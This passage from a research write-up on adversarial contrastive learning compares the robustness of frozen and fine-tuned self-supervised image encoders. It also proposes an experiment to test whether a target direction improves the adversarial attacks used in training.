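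This is the closest existing experiment to a direct test of whether a target helps, and its results favour attacks without one. It doesn't show whether the same is true for TARO or CGACL, because its targeted attack doesn't use clusters or a similarity score to choose its target, and fine-tuning lasted only ten iterations. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also describe the differences between the three encoders as small.

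### From frozen to fine-tuned encoders

Instead of freezing the encoder, many users fine-tune the whole network on their own labelled images, which can change how robust it is. An ICCV 2025 study by Çağatan and colleagues compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one on nine datasets, both frozen and fine-tuned. None of the eight had adversarial training. The table gives average accuracy over all the attacks and datasets.

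| Encoder | Frozen, linear classifier | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 31.15 | 47.63 |
| SwAV | 32.35 | 46.61 |
| SimCLR | 33.00 | 45.39 |
| DINO | 35.62 | 47.71 |
| BYOL | 36.60 | 49.54 |
| VICReg | 37.74 | 47.79 |
| Barlow Twins | 37.75 | 48.14 |
| MoCoV3 | 40.31 | 51.65 |

With frozen encoders, all seven self-supervised methods beat the supervised one, by 5.0 points on average. After fine-tuning, the average lead fell to 0.5 points, and SwAV and SimCLR did worse than the supervised method.

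Fine-tuning also changed which encoders were vulnerable. For attacks designed separately for each image, such as PGD and AutoAttack, the rank correlation between accuracy losses on ImageNet and on the other datasets was 0.79 with frozen encoders and 0.12 after fine-tuning. For universal perturbations, which apply one pattern to every image, the correlation was 0.83 with frozen encoders and 0.88 after fine-tuning.

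The averages include many weak attacks. On ImageNet, PGD at the larger of its two l-infinity budgets reduced all eight encoders to 1.5% accuracy or less. The study therefore compares more fragile encoders with less fragile ones, and its results may not carry over to adversarially trained encoders.

DeACL and ACL, which do use adversarial training, show a similar pattern. DeACL led ACL by 11 points under PGD with frozen encoders, but by only 1.4 after adversarial fine-tuning with labels. The four comparisons above of attacks with and without targets all use frozen encoders. They are useful to someone who will also freeze the encoder, but a gain of two or three points could easily disappear in fine-tuning.

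### An experiment that varies only the target

No published comparison of these methods changes the attack's direction and nothing else. DeACL's two-stage design would suit such a test, because every version could start from the same clean encoder f₁ and its training loss never uses the target. Each attack would raise

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x+\delta),\,u\big) - \mathrm{sim}\big(f_2(x+\delta),\,f_1(x)\big)$$

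where u is the target, and the second term is DeACL's usual push away from the clean representation. Only u would change:

| Target u | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| None (first term removed) | Whether a target helps at all |
| A random image from the batch | Whether any direction is enough |
| The most similar other image | Whether TARO's kind of target is better than a random one |
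| The centre of a distant cluster | Whether CGACL's kind of target is better still |
| The same, with images shuffled between clusters | Whether the pseudo-labels contribute anything |
| A random image from a different true class | How much perfect labels could add to a random target |

The last version uses labels, so it would not be a usable method. But if it did no better than a random image, more accurate pseudo-labels would probably not improve that kind of target.

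Everything else should stay fixed: the ResNet-18 encoder, the perturbation budget of 8/255, the ten attack steps of 2/255 and their random starting points, the augmentation, the batch order, the kind of batch normalisation, λ and the number of epochs. All six versions should be run with each seed. If accuracy varies by about half a point between seeds, then with five seeds a one-point difference would be about three times its standard error.

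The experimenters should also record how much each attack raises the training loss on one shared encoder. A target may help only because it makes the perturbation stronger, in which case more steps without a target might do the same.

Every encoder should be tested with identical linear classifiers, one trained on clean images and one on adversarial images, and again with the whole network fine-tuned. The results should include each of AutoAttack's four attacks separately and both of Petrov and Kwiatkowska's unsupervised attacks.

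This would take little compute. At the speed of CGACL's training on CIFAR-10, training six versions with five seeds each would take about 180 hours, or seven and a half days, on a single RTX 2080 Ti, plus testing. A second round with RoCL's training loss and its contrastive attack as the baseline would show whether a target still helps when the attack already uses negatives.
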